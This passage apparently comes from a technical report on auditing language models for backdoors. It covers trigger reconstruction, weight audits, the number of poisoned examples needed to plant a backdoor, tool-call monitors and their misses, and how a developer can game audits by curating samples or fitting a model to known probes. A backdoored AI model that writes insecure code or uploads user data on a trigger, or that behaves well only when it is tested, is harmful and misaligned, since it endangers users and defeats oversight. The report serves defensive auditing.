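| Activation matching | Activations and a clean related model | Relevant prompts ranked above chance in 8 of 8 | Not reported | Yes, or something close to it |
| Weight audit with a control | Weights, original model and training recipe | Both model sizes | Not measured | No |
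| Weight statistic for adapters | Adapter weights and clean adapters for comparison | 30 of 30 at 1.5 billion parameters, 9 of 19 at 7 billion | 0 of 4 at each size | No |

If an attacker planted the coding assistant's backdoor by repeating the region's name in hundreds of poisoned examples, trigger reconstruction is the most promising method that needs no prompt about the region. It would recover the name from the model itself. The tester would still need coding prompts to check whether the name changes the output, because general-knowledge questions would never reveal insecure code.

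High-temperature sampling also needs prompts for the right kind of work, but they don't have to mention a place. It is better at finding a distinctive payload, such as an upload to an unknown address, than an ordinary programming error. A weight audit could show that the assistant differs from a clean control, but not which requests are dangerous or whether the difference is harmful.

Fewer of these tests are useful if the backdoor is accidental. There may be no repeated phrase to extract. A weight audit would not help much, because the auditor would have to train a control without the examples that caused the problem, and nobody knows which ones those are. That leaves context variation and activation matching, which both require the tester to include the right region or something like it.

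A customer who uses the assistant over the internet can usually run only the context test. A list of 250 places is a much better starting point than the product page, but it covers only place triggers. Testing every combination of 250 places and 100 software libraries, three times each, would take 75,000 probes. Someone with the weights can narrow the search first. If reconstruction or activation matching suggests a region, a few pairs of coding tasks can show whether the region's name affects the code the assistant writes.

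### Checking the training data and watching the responses

Developers can also look for poisoned examples before training. Lamerton and Roger trained their diluted secret-loyalty models on at least seven times as much ordinary data as poisoned data. At a ratio of seven to one, a reader who picked 23 examples at random would have a 95% chance of seeing a poisoned one, but might not recognise it. Larger data sets are harder to check because the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share. In 161 training runs for *SilentCall*, no backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, and most of those that did had about 1,000 or more. If 1,000 were also enough in a data set of a million, the reader would need to check about 3,000 examples for the same chance of seeing a poisoned one. Training loss, which measures how well a model fits its data, can't replace this check, since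 four runs ended with almost the same loss but had firing rates ranging from 23% to 99.7%.

After release, an operator can check each action before it takes effect. *SilentCall* uses a small classifier to screen every tool call and a larger language model to judge the most suspicious ones in context. Together they caught all 3,181 malicious uploads and wrongly flagged 1.73% of 6,826 legitimate calls, with an average delay of about half a second. All the uploads used the same command, so the perfect score is weak evidence that the system would catch other payloads. A smaller judge model let two uploads through because the users were asking about credentials for the same storage service. A security scanner could similarly check all the code the coding assistant writes. It would have to recognise the vulnerability the backdoor inserts, but it could do so without knowing the trigger.

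## Who chooses the probes, and what a clean result may claim

A tester can reasonably start from the claimed domain if the developer has at worst made a mistake, but doing so is unsafe when the developer is the suspect, because the developer then chooses both the trigger and the inputs the tester will try. Someone who planted the region's name in the coding assistant could make ε, the share of probes with the trigger, zero by keeping place names off the product page.

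### When the developer supplies the sample

Asking the developer for a sample of real queries does not solve the problem, because the developer can edit the sample. Research on fairness audits shows how hard such editing can be to detect. In *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness*, Lafargue, Monteiro and colleagues (2025) simulated a company whose classifier favours one group. The company gives an auditor 10% or 20% of its data. The auditor divides the disadvantaged group's rate of favourable decisions by the other group's, and this ratio often has to be at least 0.8. An authority with the full data then runs seven statistical tests to check that the sample is representative.

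On three of the seven datasets, the company could produce a sample that reached 0.8 and passed every test. The most extreme case was a dataset on bank account fraud, where the ratio was 0.35 in the full data and 1.0, or perfect equality, in a 10% sample. Only about 1% of the outcomes were positive, so small changes were enough to shift the ratio. On the other four datasets, no undetected sample got above 0.54.

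Triggers can be much rarer than that. A fair sample of 10,000 requests to the coding assistant would contain about five that mention the region, and the developer could swap those five for others. General tests of representativeness would almost never detect the swap. Only 0.7% of fair samples that size would contain no mention of the region, but its absence would look suspicious only to someone who thought to count the mentions.

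Lafargue and colleagues advise auditors not to let the company choose the sample freely, and to keep access to the full data where possible. For a backdoor test, this means the tester should draw requests from the log at random. If the developer also controls the log, the customers' own records are a safer source.

The developer should not see the probes in advance either. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) considers an auditor who compares a company's answers with reference data to judge whether they are honest. It proves that a company that knows the reference data can always appear both fair and honest by picking a fair set of answers that the auditor would accept. The paper's setup assumes that such a set exists. A developer with the list of probes could similarly train a model to respond harmlessly to those exact requests, even the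 ones that contain the trigger. Public collections such as WildChat are therefore a poor source of probes when the developer is the suspect.

Volkswagen's diesel cars are a precedent. According to *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the company installed software that turned full emissions controls on only during an emissions test. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides. The software detected the test from signs such as the steering wheel's position, the car's speed and the air pressure, according to the agency's violation notice, quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*. The week after that notice, EPA (2015) told manufacturers that it might also test cars under conditions that could be expected in normal use, which is equivalent to using real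 queries as probes.

*Fairness Auditing* (Verma, Manisha and Gujar, 2026) calculates how much unfairness a company can add by switching models after an audit, if the new model only has to match the old one's answers on the cases the auditor checked. Suppose a lender has 5,000 applicants in each of two groups and approves half of each. Even if the auditor chooses the best 1,000 applicants to check, the lender can switch to a model that agrees on all 1,000 but has an approval gap of 80 percentage points between the groups. This is a worst case, because it assumes the lender can change any decision independently of the others. The gaps were smaller in the paper's experiments with actual classifiers. A tester who has the weights can avoid the problem by checking that the deployed model uses the same weights.

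### Dividing the probes among topics

A tester who controls the source still has to decide how many probes to send on each topic. Suppose the tester sorts a log of real requests into 50 topics and can send 10,000 probes. Proportional sampling matches each topic's share of the probes to its share of the traffic, while equal allocation gives each topic 200 probes. As before, a triggered probe exposes the backdoor 63% of the time.

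The table shows the expected number of detections and, in brackets, the chance of at least one. In the mixed test, 8,000 probes match the traffic distribution and the other 2,000 are split equally among the topics, 40 each.

| Requests with the trigger | Proportional | Equal | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of a topic with 0.1% of traffic | 3.15 (96%) | 63 (over 99%) | 15.1 (over 99%) |
| 0.25% of a topic with 20% of traffic | 3.15 (96%) | 0.32 (27%) | 2.6 (92%) |
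| Half of a topic with 0.01% of traffic | 0.32 (27%) | 63 (over 99%) | 12.9 (over 99%) |

In the first two rows, the trigger appears in one request in 2,000, so the backdoor harms the same number of users. Proportional sampling does equally well in both. Equal allocation is 20 times as good when the trigger is concentrated in a small topic and ten times worse when it is scattered through a large one. The tester does not know which kind of trigger to expect, and the mixed test does well in all three rows. Compared with proportional sampling, it loses four percentage points in the second row and gains more than 70 in the third.

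The choice between the mixed test and equal allocation makes no difference if the trigger is equally common in every topic. If the developer draws up the list of topics, a sensitive topic could be grouped into a larger one, so the tester should sort the requests independently. Small topics may also have too few requests. A topic with 0.01% of traffic supplies only 100 requests from a log of a million, which is enough for the mixed test but not for equal allocation.

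After an equal or mixed test, the tester cannot report the raw failure rate as the rate in use. In the first row, equal allocation produces 63 detections in 10,000 probes, or 0.63%, 20 times the true rate. The tester has to multiply each topic's failure rate by its share of traffic. Here, 31.5% of 0.1% gives the correct rate of 0.0315%.

### What zero failures establish

The detection formula also works in reverse. If p is the chance that a probe produces a flagged response, setting the chance of n clean probes, (1 − p)^n, to 5% and solving for p gives an upper bound of

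1 − 0.05^(1/n)

which is close to 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true rate were above the bound, a clean result would occur less than 5% of the time.

Kaur applies it to AdvBench, where a clean result on all 520 prompts can put an upper limit of 0.57%, or about one in 174, on the failure rate. With 10,000 clean probes, the limit is 0.03%, or one in 3,300. An assistant that answers a million requests a day could still produce about 300 flagged responses daily at that rate.

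The limit is on how often responses are flagged. To convert it into a limit on how often the trigger appears, we must assume how often the trigger sets off the backdoor and how reliably the grader detects it. With the figures assumed for the coding assistant, 10,000 clean probes imply that the trigger appears in at most one request in 2,100. If the backdoor fires only 6% of the time, that limit rises to one request in 180.

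An upper bound also doesn't tell a tester how far to change their mind. Kaur therefore defines an *evidential ceiling*, the largest factor by which one result can shift the odds between elevated and acceptable risk on a given test budget. A clean result multiplies the odds of elevated risk by

[(1 − p_u)/(1 − p_s)]^n

where p_u is the failure rate of a model with elevated risk and p_s that of an acceptable one. Kaur's main examples set p_s at half of p_u. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, a clean result on 520 prompts lowers a suspicion of 50% to about 7%. If they are 0.1% and 0.05%, it lowers it only to about 44%.

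Kaur turns this into a table of the number of clean, independent probes that each kind of claim requires.

| Claim | Failure rate 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is below a stated limit | any number | any number | any number | any number |
| The odds of elevated risk have halved | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| A model with this rate would pass less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
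| The odds have fallen tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| The odds have fallen a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

How strong a claim the tester needs depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. Kaur gives the example of a regulator who considers releasing an unsafe model a hundred times as bad as an unnecessary delay. If the odds that the model is unsafe start out even, that regulator needs them to fall a hundredfold. Kaur takes 100,000 probes as the practical limit, which rules out every claim in the last column except the upper bound, and argues that failures that rare require another kind of evidence.

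A clean result is more informative about a backdoor with a distinctive payload, because a model without the backdoor should never produce that payload. p_s is then zero, and a clean result multiplies the odds of a backdoor by the chance that the test misses it. If the trigger is as common as in the coding assistant example, 10,000 clean real queries lower a suspicion of 50% to about 4%, while the same number of clean prompts from the product page lower it only to 49.8%.

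Kaur counts a whole campaign as a single trial when the tester adapts each probe to earlier responses. A campaign that finds no bad behavior is strong evidence that a model is good only if such a campaign would usually succeed against a bad model and rarely against a good one. If those success rates are 90% and 10%, one unsuccessful campaign provides about as much evidence as 4,400 clean prompts at a failure rate of 0.1%. If the rates are 90% and 85%, five unsuccessful campaigns provide less evidence than that one. Lamerton and Roger's audits show why the second rate matters, since their auditing tool drew loyal-looking responses from an untrained model more often than from the backdoored version.

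Kaur recommends measuring the first rate with a positive control, a model known to have the fault. A tester could have a colleague plant a backdoor in a copy of the model, then check whether the test finds it.

### Why each bound holds for only one source

Suppose the coding assistant passes 10,000 prompts from its product page. The tester can say that fewer than one prompt in 3,300 of that kind would produce a flagged response. The office in the region still gets insecure code in 70% of its answers. Both statements are true because the office does not send prompts of that kind.

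Kaur makes the same point in general terms. The inputs that cause harm may be almost absent from the test source yet make up nearly all of real use, so a clean test result puts no limit on how often harm occurs in real use unless the tester can show how the two sources are related. Her finding that benchmark prompts differ measurably from ordinary queries suggests that testers cannot simply assume such a relation.

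More sophisticated estimates have the same restriction. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimate the probability of rare failures such as extremely long responses. They generate prompts by using a second language model to convert random numbers into tokens, so other researchers can reproduce the prompt source exactly. The estimates varied substantially with the choice of second model. Eshra and colleagues therefore treat each probability as a property of both the tested model and the prompt source. They use the probabilities to compare models, not to estimate how often users will see the failure.

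### Forecasting failures too rare to appear in a test

A tester with a few hundred clean responses may want to know what will happen over millions of requests. The method of Jones and colleagues, which extrapolates from the riskiest test queries, has four steps:

1. For each test query, they estimate the probability p that a response shows the unwanted behaviour. It can be tiny.
2. They convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p and spreads out the very small values.
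3. They take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of S, the share of queries that score higher. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, suggests that these points should lie near a straight line, log S = aψ + b.
4. They extend the line to S = 1/n, which gives a forecast for the most dangerous of n queries.

For example, suppose the most dangerous of 100 queries has a one in 100 million chance of a harmful response, and the most dangerous of 1,000 has a one in 10,000 chance. The number of zeros has halved, from eight to four. If the straight-line trend continues, it halves again with each tenfold increase in queries, so the forecast is one in 100 for 10,000 queries and one in ten for 100,000.

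Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 machine-written queries for each. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. Across all settings, 72% of the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value, and 34% were too low. They did not study what happens when the kind of query changes, as it could if attackers adapt or users take up new uses.

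In a later paper, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found a more efficient way to measure each query's probability of producing a harmful response, and made accurate forecasts for unseen queries. But the unseen queries came from a random split of the same set, so the study didn't test what happens when users ask for something different. They also found that harmless rewording could change a query's probability of a harmful response by several orders of magnitude.

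Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, applied the method to WildChat prompts marked as toxic, forecasting the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. For all 11 models they tested, the typical forecast was too low at some deployment sizes. At each model's worst size, it was too low by a factor of between 5 and 246. These forecasts used only 44 prompts, fewer than Jones and colleagues used. In a separate analysis with 5,000 WildChat prompts, the forecasts for four of five other measures, including response length, were too high on average.

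Schwarzer and Niekum explain that forecasts can be far too low when deployment includes a rare kind of input that the test set lacks. In their experiment with attempts to make a model reveal a password, the squared error of the forecast rose from 3.08 to 13.83 when the test set contained only the mildest type of attempt and deployment contained the others.

A backdoor trigger is an extreme case of such a rare input. If one request in 2,000 contains the trigger, a test set of 900 real queries has a 36% chance of including at least one such request. If it does, that query has a 0.7 probability of producing the payload, and the tester can see the problem without a forecast. Otherwise, the forecast will probably miss the backdoor too. Forecasting is more useful for payloads that sometimes appear without the trigger.

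### How to word a clean result

Developers rarely publish enough for readers to interpret a clean result. Kaur reviewed nine public documents from AI developers and found only one harm rate with exact counts of both failures and trials. It came from Anthropic's report on Claude 2, in which four of 328 prompts produced a response rated as more harmful than a fixed refusal. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, so readers cannot work out the rate per response, which is what matters to users.

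A statement such as "we found no backdoor" leaves out where the probes came from, how many there were, when users wrote them and what the sample excluded. For a test of the coding assistant with real queries, a tester could write:

> On 1 December 2026, we sent 10,000 requests to version 3 of the assistant and examined one response to each. We drew the requests at random from those that customers made in October and November 2026, with at most one per customer, and kept the original system prompts and settings files. The developer did not see the requests before the test. The sample excludes business accounts, requests with images and customers who declined to share their data. Our grader looks for code that would send a user's data to an outsider. It caught 90% of the examples we planted in a trial, and it flagged none of the 10,000 responses. We are 95% confident that, for requests from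 this source, fewer than one response in 3,000 contains such code. We cannot give a limit for the excluded requests, for uses that began after November, or for other kinds of fault.

If the probes came from the product page, the wording should be narrower:

> On 1 December 2026, we sent version 3 of the assistant 10,000 prompts that we had written that week from the developer's product page. The prompts contained no customer files, system prompts, or real names and addresses. The same grader flagged none of the responses. For prompts written this way, we are 95% confident that fewer than one response in 3,000 contains code that would send a user's data to an outsider. We did not test customers' own requests, so this result sets no upper limit on how often those requests would produce such code.
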